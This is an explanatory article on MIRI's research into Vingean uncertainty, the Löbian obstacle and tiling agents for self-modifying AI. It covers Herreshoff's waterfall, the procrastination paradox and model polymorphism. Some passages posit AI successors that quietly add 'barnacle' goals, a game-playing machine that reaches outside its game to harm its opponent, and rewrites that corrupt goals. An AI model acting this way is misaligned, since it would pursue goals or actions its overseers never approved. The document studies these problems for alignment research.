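# Vingean uncertainty and Vingean reflection in MIRI's alignment research

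## What is Vingean uncertainty, and where does it come from?

Vingean uncertainty is a person's uncertainty about a smarter agent when they cannot predict what the agent will do but can predict, with some confidence, what will result. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, whether a person or a program. For example, a weak chess player playing a grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's next move but can predict that the grandmaster will win.

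The name comes from Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer and academic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adapted Vinge's idea. MIRI's staff worked on the mathematics of keeping very capable AI systems safe, and the idea mattered to them because an AI that builds a smarter AI must reason about its successor without foreseeing everything the successor will do. MIRI's *New report* (2015) is about this problem.

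### The story Vinge could not write

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, while still in high school, according to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024). John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, printed it in 1966. Its hero is a chimpanzee whom surgeons have raised to human intelligence. The important story, Vinge thought, would have been the sequel, about the first human to have their intelligence amplified, and he never wrote it. He did once try something similar. Campbell's rejection letter, which Vinge recalls in a passage reproduced in Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, began: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." (Arbital was a reference website where Yudkowsky wrote up many of his ideas about AI.)

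Vinge concluded from this that a writer should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise or senile. He also argued that extrapolation breaks down when a writer imagines a greater intelligence. Mark Twain could have predicted television, but a writer imagining such a mind is like a dog trying to predict it. Once such minds exist, Vinge wrote, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", and the world will pass beyond human understanding.

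Yudkowsky's version for writers is that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. An author can cheat a little, for instance by planting the solution to a problem several chapters before the hero meets it. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so superhuman speed is easier to fake than superhuman depth.

MIRI's texts cite different sources for Vinge's remarks. Some cite the 1984 edition of *True Names*, while the *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* cites the 1993 essay that made the word "Singularity" famous. The Campbell anecdote comes from page 47 of a different book, *True Names... and Other Dangers*, a collection that Author Wars' *Bookworm, Run!* listing dates to November 1987. The 1993 citation is still fair for the general claim. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described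 science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future" as their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable. The idea was older than either text, since Vinge's own bibliography lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* as his first attempt at the Singularity in print.

### What Yudkowsky changed

In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, Vinge said he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". Yudkowsky kept Vinge's premise but rejected this conclusion.

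Yudkowsky (2008), in *Expected Creative Surprises*, started from chess. He could not predict exactly where a stronger opponent would move, because if he could, he could make those moves himself and would be at least as good. But even as a very weak player, by his own account, he could say that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would win, would sooner open by advancing the king's pawn than the king's knight's pawn, and would not allow checkmate on the next move. Kasparov would probably not leave his queen open to capture either, although there might be a reason for a sacrifice that a weak player had missed.

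A day later, in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player forecasting either man's next move can only guess at the best move on the board, and so makes the same forecast for both. Yudkowsky answered that the belief is about how the game ends, and that someone who holds it gives more probability to final positions in which Kasparov has won. He compared this to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot predict a single turn but still expects to arrive.

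Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* introduced the name and replaced Kasparov in the example with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat him in a 1997 match. If Deep Blue's programmers could have predicted each of its moves, any of them could have played as well as it did by making those moves. None of them was that strong, so building a program that played better than they did meant giving up the ability to predict its every move. But they had written the procedure that chose the moves, so they knew that it searched for positions it scored highly and that it scored wins above losses. The stronger they believed the program to be, the more confident they could be that it would win, even though they could be less sure of its next move.

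Yudkowsky calls the first half of this argument, that we can't predict the moves, Vinge's Principle; MIRI's papers call it the Vingean principle. He departs from Vinge in the second half, which he says rules out the view that we can know nothing about minds smarter than our own. He thinks we can sometimes know a good deal about such a mind even without knowing what it wants. For example, someone who found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables could infer that its makers were very clever and were moving electrical power around efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

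### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Yudkowsky used an imaginary second player to show that this kind of uncertainty differs from ordinary ignorance. At the start of a chess game, White has 20 legal moves. An observer with no idea which one Deep Blue will choose can give each a 5% chance. That forecast is not very useful, but it is well calibrated, meaning that events given a 5% chance happen 5% of the time. This is because Deep Blue will make exactly one of the 20 moves.

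RandomBlue is a program that draws its move at random from whatever forecast the observer would have made for Deep Blue in the same position. If the forecast is flat, it plays each of the 20 moves with probability 5%. The observer therefore has the same expectations about each player's next move on every turn, but expects to lose the game to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. The 2008 post described an earlier version, "Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov", which drew its moves from Yudkowsky's guesses about Kasparov. Yudkowsky pointed out that it would play worse than he did, because he would always choose the best move he could see and the randomized player would choose it only occasionally.

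To illustrate the size of the gap with made-up figures, suppose a game lasts 40 moves and 5 of the 20 options are sound each time. RandomBlue picks a sound move with probability 1/4, so it picks 40 in a row with probability (1/4)^40, or about one in 10^24. The observer cannot tell which five moves are sound, but believes that Deep Blue will choose one of them.

The difference is clearest when a move is surprising. Suppose the observer thinks a solid developing move would give the machine a 60% chance of winning and a queen sacrifice would give it 10%. The observer therefore assigns the sacrifice only a 1% probability, whether the machine is RandomBlue or Deep Blue. Then the machine plays it. If the machine is RandomBlue, the choice carries no information about how good the move is, so the observer's estimate stays at 10%. If it is Deep Blue, it chose the sacrifice because its search scored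 that move above the solid move and the 18 others. The solid move may be worse than it looked, but that alone would not put the sacrifice ahead of the other 18. It is more likely that the sacrifice is far stronger than the observer realized.

By the ordinary rules of probability this should not be possible. To keep things simple, suppose the observer has already settled on a reply to everything, so that the game depends only on the machine's moves m₁, m₂ and so on. The probability of a complete game is then the product of the turn-by-turn forecasts:

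P(m₁, …, mₙ) = P(m₁) × P(m₂ | m₁) × … × P(mₙ | m₁, …, mₙ₋₁)

The machine's chance of winning is the sum of these products over all the games that it wins. If every factor on the right is the same for Deep Blue and RandomBlue, the sums are also the same, and an observer who could compute them would have to give both machines equal chances. But 20 options a turn over 40 turns make about 10^52 sequences, which is too many for anyone to add up.

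So the contrast exists only for a reasoner who is not *logically omniscient*, meaning one who does not know every logical consequence of what it believes. The MIRI agenda illustrates the term with a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how the machine is built also knows where the ball will come out, but a real person can have the complete blueprint and still not know. Deep Blue's programmers were in that position with their own code. A logically omniscient reader of the code would have assigned 100% probability to a single move in each position (leaving aside any randomness in the hardware), and a RandomBlue drawing from that forecast would have played the same moves as Deep Blue.

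The limited observer instead has an abstract belief about how Deep Blue chooses its moves, which is that it plays well and plays to win. The observer's list of move probabilities does not contain this belief, which alone accounts for the difference between the two forecasts of the game.

### Is it true that to predict an agent is to be as smart?

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents Vingean uncertainty as a formal impossibility result. Yudkowsky's wording is necessarily more guarded.

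He limits the principle to domains too complicated for perfect play. Most adults who have played a little tic-tac-toe can play it perfectly, so no superintelligence will do better than draw against them. Chess is too complicated for that. *What is Vinge's principle?*, an explainer on AISafety.info, suggests that a domain is rich enough for the principle to apply if people keep discovering better strategies in it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* adds that a closed game may be less closed than it looks. A tic-tac-toe machine would have options beyond the nine squares if it could turn its transistors into a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

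A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* raised the harder case of someone who, with enough paper, works through Deep Blue's program by hand and gets its exact moves. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this, since he says only that the designers cannot predict the moves "without machine aid", which leaves them free to run the program. But the person with the paper has no machine. That person would be playing as well as Deep Blue, though very slowly, so it remains true that anyone who can predict its exact moves can play at least as well. The reader suspected, however, that the person was never less intelligent than the program, unless speed counts as part of intelligence. It seems best to read the principle as a claim about what a reasoner can work out in the time available. On that reading it holds for Deep Blue, and it also covers Niven's author, who has months to spend on a character's few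 seconds.

Being able to predict a more effective agent does not guarantee matching its performance. In the comments on *more on predicting agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader imagined that Alice favours teamwork, Bob favours independence, and each knows the other's preference. Each can predict what the other will do, but thinks the other's approach is inferior. One of them is wrong, and will keep doing worse than an agent they can predict, because they misjudge the value of the moves they could copy. If intelligence means success in reaching one's goals, this is a counterexample to the claim that the less intelligent cannot predict the more intelligent. The counterexample has little force in chess, where anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves and knew its record could copy them without understanding them.

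The same LessWrong post proposed measuring agents' relative intelligence by which of them can predict the other. The commenter replied that nothing would then be smarter than a true random number generator. This is right, because superior intelligence makes an agent hard to predict, but so do many other things, so unpredictability does not imply superior intelligence. A program may surprise people merely because it searches among options that humans find awkward to think about, and still be less competent than they are overall. Even the combination of unpredictable moves and a predictable result does not require a smart opponent. As a commenter on the 2008 chess post noticed, it also occurs in a game against someone who moves at random, except that the predictable result is that you win.

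To predict where the car will stop, the airport passenger has to know that the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city. Without knowing the friend's goal, the passenger couldn't predict the destination from the friend's driving skill. Commenters on the post objected that an outcome can be easier to predict than the steps leading to it even when no intelligence is involved. Nobody can calculate a pinball's path, but it will end up in the hole at the bottom. A thermostat set to 20°C will hold the room at 20°C, though nobody can say when the heating will come on.

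One strong reply to the pinball objection is that the odds for every bounce are enough to derive the ball's final position, whereas the odds for each of Kasparov's moves do not give the result of the game unless one also knows that he is trying to win. The thermostat is a better objection because it has a target. But there the observer lacks information about the weather and the number of people in the room, which a good enough forecast would supply. With Deep Blue, the observer can see the whole board and still cannot work out the move. Yudkowsky would probably not mind the comparison much, since he wrote in the same post that "intelligence" was too narrow a word for these situations and that he preferred "optimization process", a term he also applied to natural selection.

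### Agency in the eye of the observer

In *Vingean Agency*, the AI researcher Abram Demski used Vingean uncertainty to define what an agent is. Suppose Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more, and expects her actions to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he could devise for her. He cannot predict what she will do, and can narrow it down only by asking what would be good or bad for her goals. Alice is then purely a goal-seeking force to Bob, which Demski calls *Vingean agency*.

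Bob hardly needs to keep track of Alice's beliefs, which is odd because theories of rational choice normally describe an agent by its beliefs as well as its goals. If Alice wants cheese and turns left, Bob can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. If Bob becomes smart enough to calculate what Alice will do, she no longer has Vingean agency, although nothing about her has changed. Demski accepts that Vingean agency depends on the observer. Ants have very little of it for someone who understands how they find food in a kitchen, but it is usually easier to ignore the mechanism and think of them as creatures that just find the food.

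One commenter saw no problem with Vingean agency vanishing for an observer who can predict all of an agent's choices. The commenter compared it to density, which helps predict that a helium balloon will rise, but which someone who could track every molecule wouldn't need. Demski answered that the problem lies with the standard theory of agents as maximizers of expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probability). Its theorems assume an observer who can already predict all of an agent's choices, and such an observer can't see Vingean agency. Demski (2023), in *Meaning & Agency*, later treated optimization as one type of Vingean agency.

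Another commenter pointed out a weakness in the claim about beliefs: Bob may have seen evidence that, as far as he can tell, Alice hasn't. However intelligent an AI is, it will have a hard time inferring certain facts about the world if it has received no outside information, so Bob would be foolish to assume that it knows where the cheese is.

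## Why is it hard for an agent to trust a successor it cannot simulate?

Much like Deep Blue's programmers, an AI that writes a smarter AI has to decide whether to run a program whose choices it can't foresee. Arbital's *Vingean reflection* defines the term as reasoning about a thinking system, especially one very like yourself, without being able to predict exactly what it will do. The new system, which may be a separate agent or a rewritten version of the old one, is called the *successor*, and the agent that builds it is called the *parent*.

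### From a 2011 talk to a 2015 report

According to the LessWrong post *AI reflection problem*, Yudkowsky's talk at the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI, was largely about an AI that proves things about its own proofs and rewrites itself based on those proofs. The post was meant to present a solution, but each attempt to write one down came out badly wrong, so it only describes the problem.

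Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on the problem and refined their results with Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. MIRI planned a second workshop for 3–24 April 2013 and added eight people to the first group, including Stuart Armstrong, Daniel Dewey and Benja Fallenstein (MIRI, 2013). An early draft of the resulting paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), appeared on LessWrong that June. The draft was about 20,000 words long.

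*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI's technical agenda by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), has a section on Vingean reflection. It refers readers to a longer report by the same two researchers, *Vingean Reflection*, for details. MIRI released that report on 15 January 2015, though some citations date it to 2014.

### Why not just work out what the successor will do?

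Soares and Fallenstein think people are more likely to build a generally capable AI that then creates or becomes a superintelligence than to design the superintelligence directly. In that case, what the superintelligence does depends on how well the first AI reasoned about its successors. Making the first version safe does little good if it approves a rewrite in the mistaken belief that the new version will keep its goals.

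Two military systems illustrate the difficulty. Existing methods for checking programs could show that a "smart" drone obeys certain rules of engagement. It would be much harder to check an artificial general that runs a whole war, because a general has more freedom and comes up with strategies nobody expected. An AI that builds something smarter than itself faces the same kind of problem as someone checking the general.

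Backward induction is the obvious way to evaluate a plan, but it breaks the Vingean principle when the plan involves a successor. It starts from the last decision, works out what the agent will choose there, and steps back one decision at a time. Suppose a successor will face one of a thousand situations and pick one of ten actions. The parent would have to work out the successor's choice in each situation and add up the results. It would then have a complete table of what the successor will do, and could act from the table without needing the successor.

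Expected utility maximization runs into the same problem. To calculate the average value of building a successor, the parent needs to know what will happen in each situation the successor might face. The standard theory treats the parent as logically omniscient, so it assumes that a parent that has read the successor's code knows what the successor would do in every situation, even if the parent is unsure which situation will arise.

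Fallenstein and Soares therefore turned to formal proof. They considered it the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available, though they did not expect real AI systems to base everything they do on proofs. A proof can establish something about every output of a program without listing any of them. For example, a programmer can prove that a sorting program always returns a sorted list without running it. Engineers already use formal logic in this way for software that must be extremely reliable, such as autopilots.

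Yudkowsky's other reason for using proofs was that small risks add up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had a separate 1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the AI would get through 100 rewrites intact about 37% of the time, and through 1,000 rewrites about once in 23,000 tries. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves some of this risk at every rewrite. With proofs, the risk lies mostly in the axioms and does not grow with the number of steps, because everything that follows from true axioms is also true. He limited this argument to certain kinds of rewrite at an early stage of development, which would take place inside a computer chip, where events are almost perfectly predictable.

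An AI can face this problem without rewriting its code. Arbital's example is a chess program deciding whether to think for another minute. It can't know in advance what it will think, but it should expect the extra thinking to help it win. A commenter on the 2013 draft objected that any agent that takes in information constantly modifies itself, and another asked why a pocket calculator has no trouble with Löb's theorem. The best answer in that discussion was that most AI systems don't reason about how they will change. The problem arises when an agent examines its own future reasoning and tries to conclude that it will decide well.

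### A parent, a successor and two registers

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call the parent A1 and the successor A0, so the numbers decrease towards the agent that finally acts. First, let both agents reason in the same theory T, a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. T might be Peano arithmetic (PA), which is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, or any stronger theory.

A toy task from MIRI's work illustrates the model. Two registers have to hold numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Filling them correctly earns $20, leaving them empty earns $0, and filling them wrongly costs $1,000. The goal G is that the registers hold a correct pair, and the harmless default is that they stay empty.

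A0 writes a pair of numbers to the registers only if it has found a proof in T that doing so achieves G. Otherwise, it does nothing. A1 could fill the registers itself, but it is considering building A0, which is faster and can search through longer proofs. A1 follows the same kind of rule, so it must first prove that building A0 will lead to G or to the harmless default.

A1 could run A0's program in its head, see that A0 writes 2 and 6, and check the sums. The Vingean principle rules this out. In the formal model, the principle becomes a rule that A1's proofs may mention A0's actions only inside a quantifier, which is a phrase such as "for every action". A1 may still read A0's code and verify that nothing reaches the registers without a valid proof. This gives it the following, where □φ means "there is a proof of φ in T":

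(1) For every action b, if A0 takes b, then □(b achieves G).

But A1 needs something slightly different:

(2) For every action b, if A0 takes b, then b achieves G.

To get from (1) to (2), A1 has to infer that a claim is true from the fact that A0 proved it. It needs the statement □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ", for each claim φ that an action achieves G. The set of these statements for every φ is the *soundness schema* of T.

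This step fails even in the toy task, although A1 relies on T's proofs whenever it acts. Suppose A1 wants to be sure that A0 won't write 3 and 5. A1 can easily prove that 3 × 5 = 15, but it must also rule out a proof in T that 3 × 5 = 12. Such a proof would make T inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so A1 can rule it out only by showing that T is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency.

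Even if A1 solves the puzzle itself and knows that 2 and 6 are correct, it still can't prove that A0 will not write 3 and 5 and lose $1,000. Nobody who works with PA expects it to prove that 3 × 5 = 12, but an agent that reasons only in PA can't prove that PA won't do so.

### Löb's theorem

The trouble with the registers also affects true statements that T can't prove. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that if T is at least as strong as basic arithmetic and proves □φ → φ, then T already proves φ. So T proves "if φ is provable, then φ" only when it already proves φ.

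The proof is short and relies on a few facts about provability. If T proves a statement, T also proves that the statement is provable. If an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. T can also prove both of these facts about its own proofs.

Gödel's method for making sentences refer to themselves gives a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then φ". In symbols, L ↔ (□L → φ). T can then reason as follows:

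1. L implies (□L → φ), from the way L was built.
2. So if L is provable, (□L → φ) is provable too: □L → □(□L → φ).
3. If L is provable, it is also provable that L is provable: □L → □□L.
4. Putting 2 and 3 together, if L is provable, so is φ: □L → □φ.
5. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ. With step 4, this gives □L → φ.
6. But □L → φ is exactly what L amounts to, so T has proved L.
7. Since T has proved L, T also proves □L.
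8. Steps 5 and 7 give φ.

The proof of φ uses the assumption □φ → φ only at step 5, and it works for any φ. If T proved its whole soundness schema, we could take φ to be "0 = 1", and T would prove that 0 = 1. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove its own soundness schema. Gödel's theorem is the special case in which φ is "0 = 1", because "0 = 1 is not provable" means the same as "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1".

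Löb's theorem prevents an agent from promising in advance to believe whatever its successor proves, though the agent can still use a proof that it has in front of it. If A0 hands A1 a proof that 2 and 6 are correct, A1 can check it line by line and accept the conclusion. But under the Vingean principle, A1 must always decide whether to build A0 without seeing the proof, when it knows only that A0 will have found some proof that some action will succeed.

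This difficulty is called the *Löbian obstacle*. Soares and Fallenstein would like an agent to be able to reason that its successor thinks in a similar way, that its own thinking is sound, and that the successor's thinking is therefore sound too. An agent that relies on proofs can't establish that its own thinking is sound. Nik Weaver, a mathematician outside MIRI, found the same difficulty in a single machine. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013), a machine trying to rewrite its own code can't even affirm that its current reasoning is sound.

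### Successors that get weaker

PA cannot prove its own soundness, so an obvious repair is to have the parent reason in PA+1, which is PA with PA's soundness schema added. An agent that reasons in PA+1 can infer that a statement is true from the fact that A0 proved it in PA, so it can build a successor that uses PA.

However, the new schema covers only proofs in PA, and PA+1 cannot prove its own soundness either. To approve a successor that uses PA+1, the parent needs PA+2, which adds the soundness schema of PA+1. So an agent that starts with PA+2 can build one that uses PA+1, which can build one that uses PA. The chain ends with the PA agent, which cannot approve another PA agent. An axiom that the whole theory is sound, including the axiom itself, would remove the need for a stronger parent, but it makes the theory inconsistent by Löb's theorem.

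Starting with a stronger theory delays the end of the chain but doesn't prevent it. Starting with PA+1000 allows at most 1,000 handovers. If the first agent instead uses the combination of all the theories PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on, its successor must use one particular PA+n. That n could be enormous, but it is finite, and it decreases with each later handover. Mathematicians can extend the sequence of theories using infinite ordinals, which count beyond the whole numbers, but every descending sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps.

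Each successor can also prove less than its parent. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that keeps growing new ones, and the player always wins in the end, whichever heads they cut. PA can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. PA can also prove that it has a proof for every height, so PA+1 can prove the general statement, provided its soundness schema covers statements about an arbitrary number as well as fixed sentences. A successor that uses PA therefore can't prove something that its parent could prove in PA+1, although self-improvement was supposed to make successors more capable.

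An agent design *tiles* if an agent with that design can approve successors built like itself, so that the design can repeat indefinitely, like tiles on a floor. Weakening chains don't tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still attributes the serious obstacles met by proof-based work on tiling to Löb's theorem.

### Three demands that conflict

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff trace the obstacle to three principles they want a self-modifying agent to satisfy. The first is the Vingean principle. The second, the *tiling principle*, is that an agent should be able to approve successors similar to itself. The third, the *naturalistic principle*, is that an agent should treat itself as part of the world, with no special boundary between its mind and everything else. Any two are fairly easy to satisfy without the third.

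If the parent can work out exactly what its successor will do, it can check the successor's actual proof and doesn't have to assume that whatever the successor proves is true. But then the successor isn't usefully smarter than the parent. If the parent can build agents unlike itself, it can give its successor a weaker proof system than its own, and each later agent can do the same until the chain runs out.

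Giving up the naturalistic principle is more tempting. Suppose the agent has separate rules for acting on the outside world and for changing itself. An outside action needs a proof that it achieves G, while a change to the agent's own code needs only a proof that the new version will follow these same two rules. The agent can then approve a rewrite without proving that the new version's actions will succeed. It only has to prove that the new version will look for the right kind of proof, which it can see from the code. People who are confident that T is sound can conclude that the new version's actions will achieve G.

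The boundary between an agent changing itself and changing the world is unclear. Plugging in a new processor could count as either. If the rules forbid some change to the agent's code, it could build an external device to make the change, and that would count as an ordinary outside action. Weaver considered a related restriction, letting the second agent prove theorems but not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may change.

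The more relaxed rule fails without the boundary. It would let the agent approve any action that is either safe or provably approvable, in the hope that there must be a real proof of safety somewhere down the line. Let ψ be the claim "this action is approvable." By definition, if ψ is provable, then ψ holds, so T proves □ψ → ψ, and by Löb's theorem T then proves ψ itself. The same argument applies to any action, including writing 3 and 5 in the registers. The relaxed rule therefore needs the boundary, and an agent that treats itself as part of the world needs some other way to trust its successors.

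### Goals that the proof does not mention

Even if A1 could infer that a statement is true because A0 proved it, A1 would learn only that A0 achieves G or does nothing. Suppose A0 has an extra goal H, to print the answer on every printer in the building, and fills the registers only when it can prove that it will achieve both G and H. Anything that achieves both achieves G, so A1's proof still works. A0 can then build a successor with yet another goal. These extra goals are nicknamed *barnacles* because they can pile up over the generations, as barnacles do on a ship that still sails.

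This happens because A1 is a *satisficer*, which means it accepts any action that meets a fixed standard and doesn't look for the best one. A successor with a barnacle meets the standard, so A1 has no reason to prefer one without a barnacle. If H uses up the building's paper, or does something much worse, that doesn't affect A1's choice unless G rules it out. A stricter G would exclude only the harms that its designers had thought of.

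A1 could require its successor's code to contain the goal G and no other. But it would then be judging the successor by how it is built, while judging every other action by its consequences. That would bring back the special treatment of self-modification that the naturalistic principle was meant to remove. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted the goals to repeat along with the rest of the design, but a proof that G will be achieved shows only that the original goal is still there, not that no others have been added.

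## What ways around the Löbian obstacle have been found, and what does each cost?

The easiest way around the Löbian obstacle is to start with a theory strong enough for all the handovers anyone expects to need. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) quotes an adviser who suggested this. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares replied that MIRI had no plan to run agents that reason in arithmetic, and no objection to picking a big number. Its researchers wanted to know why the best models of abstract reasoning break down when a reasoner has to reason about itself, and a large stock of axioms would avoid that problem without explaining it. So they looked for designs that allow unlimited handovers.

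### Herreshoff's waterfall

The sequence of theories PA+2, PA+1, PA descends and ends at PA. Marcello Herreshoff found a sequence that ascends instead, so an agent using T₅ builds one that uses T₆. Each theory in his sequence supports trust in the next under a condition that every number meets, but none of the theories can prove that every number meets it.

The condition on n is that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF. ZF (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory) is a standard foundation for mathematics, and mathematicians generally take it to be consistent. Proofs are strings of symbols, so logicians can number them, and checking any particular number is routine. Tₙ consists of PA plus an axiom of this form for each statement φ:

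If n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then (if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ).

An agent using T₅ checks whether the number 5 encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF. It finds that 5 does not, concludes that whatever T₆ proves is true, and can therefore build a successor that uses T₆. If ZF is consistent, no number fails this check, so the chain of successors goes on forever.

Such a chain does not contradict Gödel. Suppose first that ZF is inconsistent, and that the number N encodes a proof of a contradiction. The extra axioms of T_N then have no effect, which leaves only PA. The theory before it adds the soundness of PA, and so on back to T₀, so all of these theories are sound. This argument can be carried out in ZF, so ZF proves "if ZF is inconsistent, then T₀ is consistent". Now suppose that T₀ is inconsistent. Then ZF proves that T₀ is inconsistent, because the proof of the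 contradiction is finite and can be checked in ZF. It follows that ZF proves its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too, and the same argument works for every later theory.

The drawback is that every agent in the chain believes that ZF is inconsistent, which again follows from Löb's theorem. Let F be the statement that ZF contains a contradiction, and suppose PA could prove that every theory in the sequence proves F. Each Tₙ includes PA, so Tₙ would prove that Tₙ₊₁ proves F. Tₙ would also prove that if ZF is consistent, then n passes the check, so F, which Tₙ₊₁ proves, is true and ZF is inconsistent. Since assuming that ZF is consistent leads to a contradiction, Tₙ proves F. PA can therefore show that if "every theory in the sequence proves F" is provable in PA, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it.

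No check will correct the agents, because each check covers only one number and the agents expect a contradiction in ZF to turn up later. Such an agent would bet at any odds that a long enough search will find one.

### The button that nobody presses

Besides giving an agent a false belief about set theory, the waterfall can make it fail in practice. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, illustrated this with an agent whose only goal is that someone or something presses a certain button, no matter when. Its default action is to press the button now, and it departs from the default only if it can prove that another action is at least as good. The other action is to do nothing, which leaves its code unchanged and puts it in the same situation at the next step.

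In the *procrastination paradox*, the agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button.

The argument works whenever an agent trusts its successor's reasoning enough. An agent that uses ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice) lacks that trust, so it can't prove that waiting is safe and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares concluded that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC avoids the paradox, and that anyone who removes the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back. The obstacle also affects Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

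Herreshoff's waterfall brings the paradox back. The agent using T₅ accepts whatever its successor proves in T₆, including "the button will get pressed", so it leaves the job to the successor, which leaves it to the next. Their false belief about ZF makes this look reasonable. Each agent is in effect waiting for one that reaches the number encoding a contradiction in ZF, because that agent could no longer trust a successor and would have to press the button itself.

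### Trusting a successor about less

In Fallenstein's repair, the *consistency waterfall*, each theory proves only that the next one is consistent. All the theories are sound, so the agents no longer believe anything false about ZF.

An agent that knows T₆ is consistent can accept T₆'s proof of any claim that a single counterexample, checkable by computation, would refute. Suppose T₆ proves that the AI will not destroy the world at any time step, in an environment that a computer could simulate. If the AI did destroy the world at some step, T₆ could also prove that, because the events up to that step can be computed. T₆ would then be inconsistent, so if T₆ is consistent, the claim is true.

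The agent can rely on its successor's proof of a claim only if a finite number of steps could refute the claim were it false. No number of steps without a press refutes "Someone will press the button eventually", so the agent can't rely on its successor's proof of it and presses the button now.

The drawback is that an agent can't delegate a goal that has no deadline. This is less restrictive than it sounds. Fallenstein and Soares considered an agent that adds up its rewards over all future steps, giving later rewards less weight so that the total is finite. A plan is at least as good as the default if, for every pair of times T and S, the rewards the plan has earned by T, plus the most it could still earn afterwards, are at least as great as what the default has earned by S. If the plan is worse, some pair of times will fail this test. The agent can therefore trust its successor's proof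 that the plan is at least as good.

### The number κ

Agents in both waterfalls must give each successor a different theory. Fallenstein's other design lets parent and successor use the same one. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft called it *parametric polymorphism*, and MIRI later called it *model polymorphism*. The theory has an extra symbol, κ (kappa), which stands for a whole number that nobody specifies. An agent doesn't have to prove that an action is safe forever, only that it is safe for κ steps. The theory, Tκ, is PA plus this axiom for each statement φ:

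If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Suppose the successor acts only when it has proved in Tκ that its action is safe for κ steps. The parent's axiom lets the parent conclude only that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps. The parent also checks that building the successor, which takes one step, does no harm. Together, these prove that the parent's own action is safe for κ steps. (If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.) The successor uses the same standard and the same theory, so it can approve a successor of its own in the same way.

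The theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the extra axiom adds nothing to PA. Now suppose everything Tκ proves is true when κ is 6. When κ is 7, the axiom means that anything Tκ proves about κ is true of 6, which we have just supposed. So the axiom is true for 7, and by the same reasoning for 8 and every later number.

An outside observer can see that an agent that is safe for κ steps, for every κ, is safe forever, but the agent can't draw that conclusion. It can't even assume that κ is reasonably large. If its designers add the axiom κ > 2, then Tκ proves κ > 2, and the trust axiom gives κ − 1 > 2, or κ > 3. Repeating the argument gives κ > 4, κ > 5 and so on, and no whole number satisfies all of these. The agent therefore plans for a future of unknown length, which may already be over as far as it can prove. At the next step it plans again with the same κ.

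The possibility that κ is 0 at least makes the agent press the button. The goal becomes "the button gets pressed within κ steps", and pressing it now counts as 0 steps. If κ is 5, the agent can leave the job to a successor, but if κ is 0, it has to press the button now. The agent can't rule out 0, so it can't prove that waiting is good enough.

### Copies, notebooks and staying the same

By the summer of 2015 MIRI had two designs that dealt with both problems, but its researchers weren't satisfied with either. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, which Demski posted on 3 July 2015, describes three stricter tests from a MIRI workshop. The tests concern *naturalistic trust*, which means treating the output of a known copy of one's own reasoning as being as good as one's own output.

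In the imitation test, an agent faces a decision that would take a lot of computation. It sees a copy of itself choose an action in a situation that is the same in every relevant way, and it can prove that the copy takes only provably safe actions. The agent should be able to save time by taking the same action. A waterfall agent can't, because it trusts the theory its successor uses, but the copy uses the agent's own theory. An agent using model polymorphism can't either, because it can conclude only that the copy's action is safe for κ − 1 steps, and it needs safety for κ steps.

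The notebook test is about whether an agent can trust its past self. An agent that is running out of memory proves a difficult theorem and writes it in a notebook. A week later, it reads the entry and knows that it must have proved the theorem, but because of the Löbian obstacle it can't conclude that the theorem is true.

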